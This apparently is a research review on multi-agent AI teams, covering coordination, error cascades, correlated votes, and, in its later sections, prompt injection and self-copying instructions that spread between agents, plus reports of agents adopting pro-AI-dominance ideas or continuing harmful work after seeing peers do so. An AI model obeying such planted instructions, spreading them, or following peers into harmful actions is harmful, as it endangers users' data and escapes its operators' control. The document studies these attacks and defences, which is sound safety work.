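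Each setting needed its own fix. With the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the single agent. In the clinic, the most effective instructions were to offer urgent patients no alternative to a same-day visit, use information from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. For group orders, the best simple fix was to block checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With this block, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, though 46% of those failed runs also succeeded when the researchers just ran them again.

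Adding a lead agent did not reliably help. With group orders, allowing only a lead to check out worked no better than running the task again. In the hardest release scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. The score rose to 95% when everyone knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the least important change at the start. Knowing the priorities seems to have mattered more than having a lead, because Opus 5 agents that knew them scored 97% without one. The 95% and 97% figures come from only about five runs each.

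The improved teams beat the single agent, but the single agent did not get the same help. In the release setting, for example, nobody told it the manager's priorities. *PACE* recommends giving any verifier to both sides of a comparison, and the same should apply to instructions. The experiments show that good rules can repair a team, but they leave open whether a repaired team would beat a single agent with equally good instructions.

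### When a handover is worth its cost

Agents lose information whenever one hands work to another, even when they share a goal. A summary cannot contain more information about the task than the text it summarises. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites Tran and Kiela's argument that, for this reason, a single agent makes better use of a fixed number of reasoning tokens than agents that pass each other summaries. But a single agent may make more mistakes as its context fills up, whereas a new agent starts with a short context. In the paper's model, splitting a task becomes worthwhile beyond a certain length, provided the long-running agent's errors eventually exceed a new agent's by more than the loss caused by one handover.

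Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error on each of its first ten steps, 2% on each of the next ten, 3% on each of the ten after that and 4% on each of the last ten, and any error fails the task. It completes a 20-step task 74% of the time and a 40-step task 36% of the time. If a new agent takes over every ten steps and 5% of handovers fail, the success rates rise to 78% and 57%. If 15% of handovers fail, the rates are 70% and 41%, so splitting the work lowers the success rate on the shorter task but still raises it on the longer one. An operator can estimate the error rate per step and the handover failure rate by letting some test runs continue with the same agent and handing others to a new one at the same point.

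Splitting a task among agents can raise or lower the number of tokens used. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), single agents and pairs passed a similar share of 15 tests, but the single agents used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test. The pairs also exceeded their limits on time or tool calls more often. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), however, a single agent used about four times as many input tokens as a team. The single agent's prompt contained the instructions for every role each time it ran, while each agent in the team received only its own. A single agent that loads instructions when it needs them could avoid using many of those extra tokens.

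### A way to decide

The mail-order firm from the first section, which wants to merge duplicates and update addresses for 12,000 customers, could make its decision in this order:

1. Run one agent on a sample of the real work, perhaps 200 customers, and compare the resulting records with the correct ones. The success rate and cost of this run are the figures that a team has to beat. If the agent fails because it lacks access or has unclear instructions, more agents will have the same problem.

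2. Find the parts that an agent can finish and check without waiting for another part. Once the duplicates are gone, each address lookup is separate, so several agents could each take a batch of customers. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is different. If five agents each invent a rule, the database will contain five kinds of mistake, so one agent should propose the rule and someone should test it before any merging starts.

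3. Look at what the remaining parts need from each other. If they need only a finished result, an orchestrator with subagents is enough, and each subagent should write to its own files or records. If they keep changing the same records, one agent should do the work. Messages between peers make most sense when agents are exploring and a discovery by one can help the others, as in the search for security flaws. If the agents serve different people, someone also has to set the priorities before the agents start.

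4. Add agents a few at a time and compare the total cost per correct result. In tests of web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents. But the total kept rising beyond that point, and the total is what the owner pays for.

The comparison in the last step should include rerunning the single agent when it fails. Suppose one agent costs $2 per job and succeeds 70% of the time, while a team costs $8 and succeeds 85% of the time. If a reliable test can detect failed jobs, the firm can give the single agent up to two more attempts. Hard jobs tend to fail repeatedly, so suppose each further attempt succeeds only 30% of the time. The single agent then also reaches 85%, at an average cost of about $3 per job. Without such a test, the firm would not know which jobs to repeat.

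The number of agents may affect the ethics of a solution as well as its cost and success. In Anthropic's simulations of a consultancy and a software team, groups of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. For work such as pricing or dismissals, where an effective plan can harm people, the firm should compare the solutions' effects on those people as well as how well they meet the goal.

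## How mistakes spread and become agreed

A team of agents can agree on a wrong answer even if nobody has tampered with the team. One agent makes a guess, another repeats it without saying that it is uncertain, and the rest treat their agreement as evidence. This usually results in premature consensus, in which a group settles on an answer before anyone has checked the evidence. Attackers can also plant falsehoods, which spread in the same way and are covered in the next section.

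### A guess restated as fact

In the mail-order example, the matching agent based its telephone rule on only fifty records. Suppose it reports this, but the orchestrator shortens the report to "same number, same customer" before sending it to the merging agent. If the fifty records form 25 pairs and the rule is wrong for one pair in twenty, there is still a 28% chance (0.95^25) that all 25 pairs fit it. The merging agent can't allow for this because the shortened report leaves out how few records the rule is based on.

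In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the same mistake into six software frameworks for building agent teams, because ordinary mistakes appear at random and are therefore hard to study. The mistake was a plausible but outdated notice, in the first agent's instructions, that a data source had moved. They counted another agent as adopting the mistake if it repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the mistake, even in teams that included a reviewer or quality checker.

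In the two frameworks where one central agent directs the others, a mistake that began with the central agent reached the whole team. When it began with a worker, the adoption rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other, because the mistake could spread only if the central agent accepted it. An operator who can check only some messages should therefore start with those the central agent sends.

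These adoption rates are probably higher than those for an ordinary mistake, because models tend to treat their own instructions as authoritative. Xie and colleagues also inserted plain false claims through ordinary channels such as messages and retrieved documents. In most combinations of framework and task, the claim almost never appeared in the final output, but in one it appeared in 47% of runs.

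### Repetition taken for confirmation

Once several agents have restated a claim, the next agent sees what looks like independent support. In Xie and colleagues' model, every agent that holds a mistake has a probability β, in each round, of passing it to each agent that reads its output. An agent that reads *k* mistaken agents therefore adopts the mistake with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. For teams in which all agents read each other, β = 0.37 fitted the data best. At that value, an agent adopts the mistake 37% of the time if it reads one mistaken agent, 60% if it reads two and 75% if it reads three. The model gives each copy full weight, even if all of them come from the same guess.

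Agents also drop the mistake at some rate δ per round. A mistake that few agents hold will spread if βρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius of the team's connection matrix) measures how densely the agents are linked. In a team of *n* agents that all read each other, ρ is *n* − 1. With five agents and β = 0.37, βρ is about 1.5, while the fitted value of δ was 0.025. Even if β fell to 0.1, δ would have to exceed 0.4 for the mistake to die out.

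The condition is less useful for a strictly one-way pipeline. In that case ρ is zero, so the formula predicts no growth, but a mistake can still travel from the first agent to the last, as it did in the experiments. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a rough guide and warn against using it to predict the risk in a real system.

Agents also follow each other when they see only a count of earlier choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment on people's taste in music. Each agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently, while others saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For all 13 models tested, seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from those made independently. When the list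 also put the most popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

In the original experiment with people, popularity moved back towards independent taste in 15 of 16 groups. Among the agents, it did not do so consistently. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when songs were sorted by popularity. The comparison is loose because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. Songs also have no correct answer, so the experiment shows how early choices become fixed but not how often a group gets a fact wrong.

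An operator can measure this tendency without running a whole team. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) predicted how far posts would spread through a simulated social network from a single agent's responses. The predictions worked only when the measurements included how many of the agent's contacts had already shared the post. For a working team, the equivalent test would be to show one agent the same false claim backed by no colleagues, then by one, two and three, and record how often it accepts the claim.

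### Correct minority answers dropped

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in debates that end in a wrong answer. They ran teams, typically of three, five or seven agents, on 7,300 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine, ethics and programming. In most non-programming tasks, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. It then saw the others' answers, confidence and explanations and could revise its own answer, for up to five rounds in total. If the agents still disagreed at the end, a moderator chose an answer.

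The teams failed 3,543 tasks, and Pitre and colleagues analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. They used a language model to sort the errors into six broad categories: reasoning, use of tools and evidence, communication, consensus, coordination and recovery from earlier mistakes. Its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200 debates. The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, from a small Llama model to GPT-OSS-120B. The strongest commercial models may fail less often or in different ways.

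Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning errors became less common in that round, and consensus errors became more common. In later rounds, failures to correct earlier mistakes made up a growing share of errors. Debates that ended in agreement after one round were correct 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. Agents agree sooner on easy questions, so this difference doesn't show that longer debates do harm.

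In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) made a fairer comparison by having agents vote on the same questions before and after debate. They tested ten groups of three agents on common-sense questions, general knowledge and school mathematics. Debate lowered the group's accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and subject, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but the largest was a fall from 40% to 28%. On mathematics, debate helped slightly more groups than it harmed.

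Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. All three models tested were small and are now old. The agents were also instructed to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", which may have encouraged them to defer.

In Pitre and colleagues' results, the first majority also strongly influenced the outcome. A correct majority in the first round led to a correct final answer about 91% of the time, whereas a wrong majority led to a correct answer only 34% of the time. Based on their figures, debates in which a correct minority faced a wrong majority ended correctly about 41% of the time with three agents but only about 12% of the time with seven.

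This helps explain why increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they suppressed more correct minority answers and failed more often after an agent had declined to answer.

### Corrections received but not used

Almost every debate contains an error, even if it succeeds. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91% of a sample of 500 successful debates. The table shows how often each kind of error appeared in those debates and in failed debates on the same sets of tasks, excluding programming tasks.

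| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Communication | 35% | 18% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| – of which premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| – of which keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Failed teams reasoned badly about as often as successful ones, and differed mainly in what they did after the bad reasoning. In 60% of the failed debates, an agent offered a correction or a different interpretation, but the group carried on with the original interpretation.

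Part of the difference comes from the method. A debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition, so the 94% figure adds little information. Pitre and colleagues also labelled the two groups using different instructions. Those for the failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while those for the successful debates did not reveal the outcome. The researchers therefore interpret only the large differences, such as 8% versus 60%.

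Agreement seems to make later corrections less effective. After premature consensus, agents later ignored a correction about 1.6 times as often as in debates that had reached the same round without such consensus. The agents' confidence was not a useful warning sign. It rose by about 10 percentage points during failed debates and by 6 points during successful ones, and agents in failed debates finished with an average confidence of 89%.

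Correcting a mistake late also means undoing more work. If the mail-order firm discovers the faulty telephone rule before the merge, it has to change one sentence, but after the merge it has to separate the customers again and repeat every address lookup that used the combined records. Xie and colleagues measured how much faulty material built up in a software team. A correction at the second step came after one round of work based on the mistake, and a correction at the sixth step came after about four. This measurement does not show that agents are less willing to accept a late correction.

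### Voting and shared errors

Shared mistakes weaken a vote, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of them are right 94% of the time:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If the five always err together, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. Real teams fall between these extremes. Suppose one question in ten is a trick question that fools all five agents, which accounts for half of each agent's errors. On the other questions, each agent is independently right about 89% of the time, which keeps its overall accuracy at 80%. The majority is then right on 89% of all questions, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 90%.

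| How the agents' errors are related | Majority is right | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 0.1% |
| Half of the errors shared by all five | 89% | 17% |
| All errors shared | 80% | 20% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a result. A unanimous answer is almost certainly right when the agents are independent, but about one in six is wrong when half of their errors are shared.

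Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence real models provide. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth can be estimated as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, it would never be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous even to people, which makes the judges look more alike in their errors. But on pairs where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

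A panel may therefore do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 91% for the best model alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat the models' average score of about 75% by nearly ten points, so it would be useful to someone who had no way of knowing which model was best. The paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong.

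The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98% of the questions and cites this as evidence that the group "knows" the answers. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer 99% of the time (1 − 0.75^15). The 98% figure is therefore not evidence that a better way of combining the answers could recover the correct ones.

Agents that run the same model can also make the same choices even when they aren't voting on anything. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

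### When to trust a lone report

Two of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 show why a general instruction to be more sceptical is a poor solution. In the first, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts that each described part of that world, and one of them gave false reports at a fixed rate. Anthropic never told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

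The second experiment is the group decision described in the first section. Groups running most of the models usually chose wrongly when the decisive facts were split among the agents. Psychologists call this way of splitting facts a hidden profile and have used it to study human groups since the 1980s. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains that people mention facts everyone knows more often than facts only they know, and that they prefer to share facts that support the option they already favour.

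In the scout experiment, the listener does badly if it trusts a lone report that is false. An operator could protect it from many of these reports by telling agents to ignore any claim that no second agent supports. But the same instruction would make the group in the hidden-profile experiment do badly, because the group would discard the decisive facts, each of which only one agent has. An instruction to believe every colleague would keep those facts in use but leave the listener exposed to false reports.

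A better rule would depend on why only one agent made the report. In the scout experiment, other scouts had looked at the same thing and reported something different, whereas in the hidden profile the other agents had never seen the fact. An agent can therefore discount a report that conflicts with other observations of the same thing and keep one that no other agent could have made. To do this, it has to know what each colleague looked at. Anthropic did not test such a rule on both tasks. It did find that every model understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but the models did not reliably act on this without a prompt.

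### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to have each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. In most of Wynn and colleagues' comparisons, a vote on these first answers was more accurate than a vote after debate. Most of Pitre and colleagues' debates also began with independent answers, but the agents could abandon them from the second round on. The harness should therefore save the first answers and ask any agent that changes its mind which new fact or flaw in the reasoning persuaded it.

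Independent voting does not work when each agent holds different facts, because no agent can find the right answer alone. It then seems sensible to have all the agents list what they know before any of them states a preference, though none of these experiments tested that order.

Attaching sources to claims has more direct support. Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts messages between agents, splits them into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims the agents have already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the agent that made them, along with the conflicting evidence. It treats all other claims as uncertain. On the setting that uses the least computation, it labels them as uncertain and delivers them. On the strictest setting, it tries to verify each one first.

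Xie and colleagues tested the program by planting false claims, most of them disguised as official policy or urgent security fixes. "Clean runs" in this table are those that produced a usable result without the false claim.

| Protection | Clean runs | Tokens per clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,700 |
| Program, cheapest setting | 88% | 21,200 |
| Program, strictest setting | 93% | 57,600 |

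The difference was smaller for undisguised claims, which are closer to ordinary mistakes. Agents that reviewed their own messages produced clean results in 73% to 97% of runs, depending on the framework, compared with 92% to 99% for the program's setting that used the fewest tokens. The extra tokens are therefore easier to justify when agents read material from outside the team.

The program also had to be able to block messages. When Xie and colleagues let it detect false claims but not block them, only 3% of runs avoided the false claim, about the same as with no protection. The detection-only runs also used nearly five times as many tokens as unprotected ones. Agents can apparently ignore a warning easily when the false claim remains in their context.

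Recording dissent has weaker support. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority answers but did not test whether this improves results. Telling agents to value accuracy may not be enough. Wynn and colleagues promised agents a reward for each correct answer, but the agents did not abandon significantly fewer correct answers. A harness could instead require the final report to include the strongest minority answer and the check that ruled it out.

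Disagreement can also help show which answers to check. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% of the time when at least one judge dissented. An operator who can check only some cases could focus on the disputed ones and add a small random sample of the unanimous ones, since some of those will be wrong too. Pitre and colleagues have trained a model to predict premature consensus one round ahead, an approach related to the monitoring methods discussed later.

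Mixing models from different companies helps only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between errors was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from rival companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so upgrading a team's models could make their errors less independent even as each model becomes more reliable.

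*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) likewise found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers, although it compared them on only 46 questions. A mixed team can also include a model that makes the others less accurate. In Wynn and colleagues' general-knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini alone was right 83% of the time, but a group of it and two weaker models was right only 63% of the time after debate. Pitre and colleagues tested mixed and same-model teams on different questions, so their results don't show which kind of team is better.

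An operator who wants to know whether a second model adds anything can run both on about 200 past tasks with known answers and count how often they fail on the same ones. If each fails 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both should fail on about 8 tasks. If both fail on 30, the second model will miss most of what the first one gets wrong.

Giving agents access to evidence had the largest effect of any change that Pitre and colleagues tested. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve relevant passages reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Retrieval also made premature consensus less common. However, agents without retrieval had to answer from memory, so the gain probably came largely from having the facts at all, which would have helped a single agent too. Assigning the agents roles had no detectable effect, and adding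 a supervisor made them switch answers less often without reducing failures overall.

More than a third of the debates with retrieval still failed. Across all the failed debates, agents ignored a relevant result or kept it to themselves in about 9% of cases. Access to retrieval is therefore more useful if the harness also requires agents to look things up and pass on what they find. In the mail-order team, the harness could require the merging agent to test the telephone rule on 200 new pairs, comparing names and dates of birth, before it merges anything. If the rule is wrong for one pair in twenty, the chance that all 200 pairs fit it is less than 1 in 10,000.

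## Planted falsehoods and instructions that pass from agent to agent

An outsider can harm a team of agents without breaking into any of its machines, by placing text where one of the agents will read it. The text could be in an email, a web page, a shared document or, at the mail-order firm, the comment field of a customer record. It can contain:

- A planted claim, which is a false statement that agents come to believe. If a comment states that everyone in a certain street has moved, the address agent may replace correct addresses with wrong ones.
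- An injected instruction, which is a command hidden in content that the agent should only read. The comment might ask for a copy of the customer list. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- A self-copying instruction, which also makes the agent pass the command on, for example in its report to the orchestrator. Each agent that reads the report can then obey the command and spread it further.

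An attacker can combine a planted falsehood with an instruction, as the defamatory message in the laboratory test did, but the two need different checks. A team can check a claim against evidence. An instruction is neither true nor false, so the team has to check whether it came from someone entitled to give it.

### Early demonstrations

In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed that an instruction could copy itself from one agent to the next in a connected team. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues placed a manipulated image in one agent's memory, and the image spread through a simulated population as agents interacted in pairs. Cohen and colleagues built a worm that targeted email assistants. The assistants automatically stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages, so they sent the planted text out again.

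In these attacks, the software around the agents did much of the copying because it stored incoming text and images unchanged. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the case it studies, in which an agent has to adopt an idea and then persuade others.

Ju and colleagues (2024) studied planted claims instead of instructions in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*. Early research on planted claims often used simple question-and-answer tasks, which provide little evidence about a team of agents that plans and carries out a longer job.

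### Planted claims in realistic tasks

In *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Mi and colleagues (2025) aimed to get closer to real work by writing 108 tasks for teams of agents. They prepared four to eight plausible but false arguments for each task. A planning agent divided the task, the other agents chose whom to message and what to write, and a concluding agent wrote the final result.

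Li and colleagues planted the arguments in one agent's instructions, in one agent's tool, or in a document database that all the agents could search. On average, these attacks reduced the share of tasks completed from 87% to 68%. A language model scored how closely the final result matched what the attacker wanted, on a scale from 0 to 10, and this score rose from 1.3 to 4.7. Without a defence, the agents' work moved closer to the attacker's aim with every round of messages.

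The defence, ARGUS, adds a correcting agent that reads and rewrites messages on some channels between agents. It starts with the channels that lie on the most routes through the team. The correcting agent checks each message against its own model's stored knowledge, corrects statements that seem false, and guesses which false claim the attacker is trying to spread. In the next round, it moves to the busiest and most central channels whose messages resemble that claim.

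This table shows averages over the four models and three injection points.

| Protection | Match with the attacker's aim (0–10) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 71% |
| Agents re-examine what they read | 4.4 | 72% |
| A program cuts links to suspect agents | 3.9 | 71% |
| ARGUS | 3.4 | 78% |

The paper describes the gain in completed tasks as about 10%, but this is a relative increase, equal to 7 percentage points. ARGUS therefore reversed less than half of the drop in completed tasks that the attacks had caused. Claims in the shared database were the hardest to correct, perhaps because agents could retrieve them again after a correction.

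Letting the correcting agent change channels lowered the attacker's score more than giving it the correct facts did. When the false claims came from one agent's instructions, the score was 3.5 with ARGUS. It rose to 4.5 when the correcting agent could not change channels, but fell only to 3.3 when Li and colleagues gave that agent the correct facts. This was still far above the 1.3 of an unattacked team. The remaining damage probably came from messages that never reached the correcting agent, or from agents that kept treating the claim as true.

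All the planted claims contradicted something the models had learned in training. But the correcting agent could not have known from training whether a particular customer had moved, so the mail-order firm would need an agent that queries the postal service to check claims like that.

### Instructions that spread among newer models

Papadopoulos and colleagues used a language model to develop messages that spread well, then tested them in two settings. One was a programming project with six agents. The researchers instructed one agent to promote an idea and allowed it only to message the others. They counted another agent as converted if, at the end of the project, its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

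Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread among agents running most of the models. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest.

In the other setting, agents met in pairs, talked for ten turns each and then lost their context, so an instruction could survive only in files. The messages asked for actions such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting someone's files. An agent that saved the message in the file that the harness loads into its instructions passed it on in 55% of its later meetings. An agent that saved it in an ordinary file passed it on in only 17%, mostly because it never brought the subject up. More capable models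 were not always safer. Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped nearly all transmission, even of messages that the researchers had developed specifically to overcome the warning. The warned agent often persuaded the other one to delete the instruction. Agents also passed on fewer messages when they had tasks to do, largely because the work distracted them.

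Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a local copy of Moltbook, where their text messages failed to spread. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. They conclude that the threat is real but limited at present. However, their agents were mostly idle and had little earlier work in their context, and the researchers developed the messages for only two models.

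Agents can spread an instruction even if they never message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workplaces and social groups of three to twelve people. Each person had a personal assistant with its own private memory. People asked their assistants to read and write files, then exchanged those files. The researchers planted an instruction in one document. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight handovers.

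This attack relied on an outside service that the attacker controlled. Whenever an assistant sent the service a new file, the service restored the instruction. When the assistants had to reproduce the instruction from memory, it deteriorated with each handover. A firm can therefore disable the version that uses the service by blocking connections to addresses it has not approved, but OpenClaw lets agents contact any public address by default.

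Agents may also follow each other's example without any planted instruction. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson writes that during a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, measured a similar tendency. They gave four models a record of harmful work already under way and told them to continue. In 20 scenarios, the models took harmful actions 0% to 5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40% to 95% of the time after receiving the record. The rates with the record were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result.

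The record appeared as the agent's own earlier work, which may be more persuasive than a message from another agent. Wu and colleagues also did not test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on. Still, the result suggests that teams handing over a half-finished job could, as a precaution, give the new agent the original task and a checked description of the current state, but not the previous agent's plan for the next step.

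### Associations that a content filter would miss

The attacks described so far all contain something a careful reader could recognise as false or suspicious. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a less visible influence. Certain three-digit numbers make a particular model more likely to name a particular animal, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. Weckbecker and colleagues told the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and spread its enthusiasm. Each agent then spoke only to the next.

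The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, but later agents still often named it more than they did after a conversation about a random number. The effect weakened along the chain. For lions, the linked numbers produced on average 20 times as many mentions as random numbers in the first agent and about twice as many in the sixth. At the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

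The effect on truthfulness was very small. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that had made the model answer more truthfully with numbers that had made it answer less truthfully. The third agent's accuracy differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points between the two. The conversation itself seems to have lowered accuracy more, from 79% without one to about 74% after one with either kind of number. The conference version of *Thought Virus* has a subtitle that describes the results better, with "Spreading Subliminal Biases" instead of "Viral Misalignment".

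Open persuasion and hidden associations therefore pose different problems. The messages in *Mind Viruses* strongly changed behaviour and kept spreading at a steady rate, but agents could recognise them once they were warned. The associations in *Thought Virus* had weak effects that faded, but they survived rewording, and a filter for lions would have found nothing. A warning about suspicious ideas may not help either, because the agent receives no idea it could reject.

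Even the hidden associations left traces, because the agents openly discussed a number unrelated to any task, which a check for irrelevant content could detect. The link between number and animal also differs from model to model, so an agent running another model might pass on the number without acquiring the bias. Weckbecker and colleagues tested only two small models from 2024.

On this evidence, an operator should deal with openly worded instructions first, though that could change if someone finds associations with larger effects in current models. Anderson also suggests that Papadopoulos and colleagues may have found spread easy to prevent partly because the ideas that would arise in a real group of agents are hard to simulate.

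Agents can also influence each other in ways that are hard to see. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents with ordinary instructions acquired antisocial traits after playing competitive games, and the effect was stronger when their opponents had malicious instructions. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that agents in simulated social networks often changed their beliefs without showing it in their messages.

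### When an instruction spreads and when it dies out

Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by the average number of people that each infected person infects. For a self-copying instruction, a simple estimate is:

contacts per round × chance of acceptance × rounds active

Suppose an agent carrying the instruction sends messages to four others in each round, each message has a 0.3 chance of infecting its recipient, and the agent stays active for two rounds. It infects 4 × 0.3 × 2 = 2.4 others on average. Those infect about six more, who infect about fourteen. If a filter blocks 60% of transmissions, each agent infects 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96 others on average, so each generation tends to be smaller than the last and the spread dies out.

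Other measures change other parts of the calculation:

| Measure | Calculation | Agents infected by each agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 0.3 × 2 | 2.4 |
| Filter blocks 60% of transmissions | 4 × 0.3 × 2 × 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Agents message two others instead of four | 2 × 0.3 × 2 | 1.2 |
| Quarantine after one round | 4 × 0.3 × 1 | 1.2 |
| Two contacts and quarantine after one round | 2 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.6 |

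A result just below 1 is a poor target, because the instruction can still reach many agents before it disappears. If each agent infects *R* others on average, the instruction reaches an average of 1/(1 − *R*) agents in a large population, including the first. That is 25 agents when *R* is 0.96. If the filter blocks 80% instead of 60%, *R* is 0.48 and the average is about two agents.

Xie and colleagues' condition for the spread of a mistake, βρ > δ, expresses the same idea, where 1/δ is the average number of active rounds. Papadopoulos and colleagues use a version without rounds, in which an instruction spreads if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of transmission at each meeting. At their measured rate of 55%, two meetings would be enough, while at 17% it would take about six.

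Real teams differ from this model in several ways. Shared memory has the largest effect on the number of contacts, because one note can reach every agent that loads the file. The note also stays active until someone removes it, and a filter on messages does not block or remove it. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful goals could survive in memory through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

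The average chance of acceptance is misleading when all the agents run the same model. An average of 0.3 could mean that every attack has a 30% chance with each agent, or that three attacks in ten work on every agent and the rest work on none. An attack that works on every agent would infect 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 others, and blocking 60% of transmissions would still leave 3.2 infections.

In a small team, agents also run out of new contacts. If five agents all message each other, the first agent reaches the same four agents in both rounds. It infects 4 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 2.0, instead of 2.4.

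Instructions can also change as agents reword them. In one chain in *Mind Viruses*, a message about American dominance became one about the agents' dependence on Linux, and the agents kept passing it on. A filter that looked for the original idea would have missed the later version.

### Defences

Separating data from instructions addresses the cause of prompt injection most directly. Developers can train a model to treat marked passages as data, but this requires access to the model. They can also mark those passages in the prompt, which works with any model. Neither method is fully reliable, because the model still receives everything as text.

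The harness can enforce a stricter separation by limiting what agents may send each other. If the agent that reads customer comments can return only a street, a town and a postcode in separate fields, there is almost no room for an instruction to copy and forward a message. A false address would still fit, so the facts need checking too.

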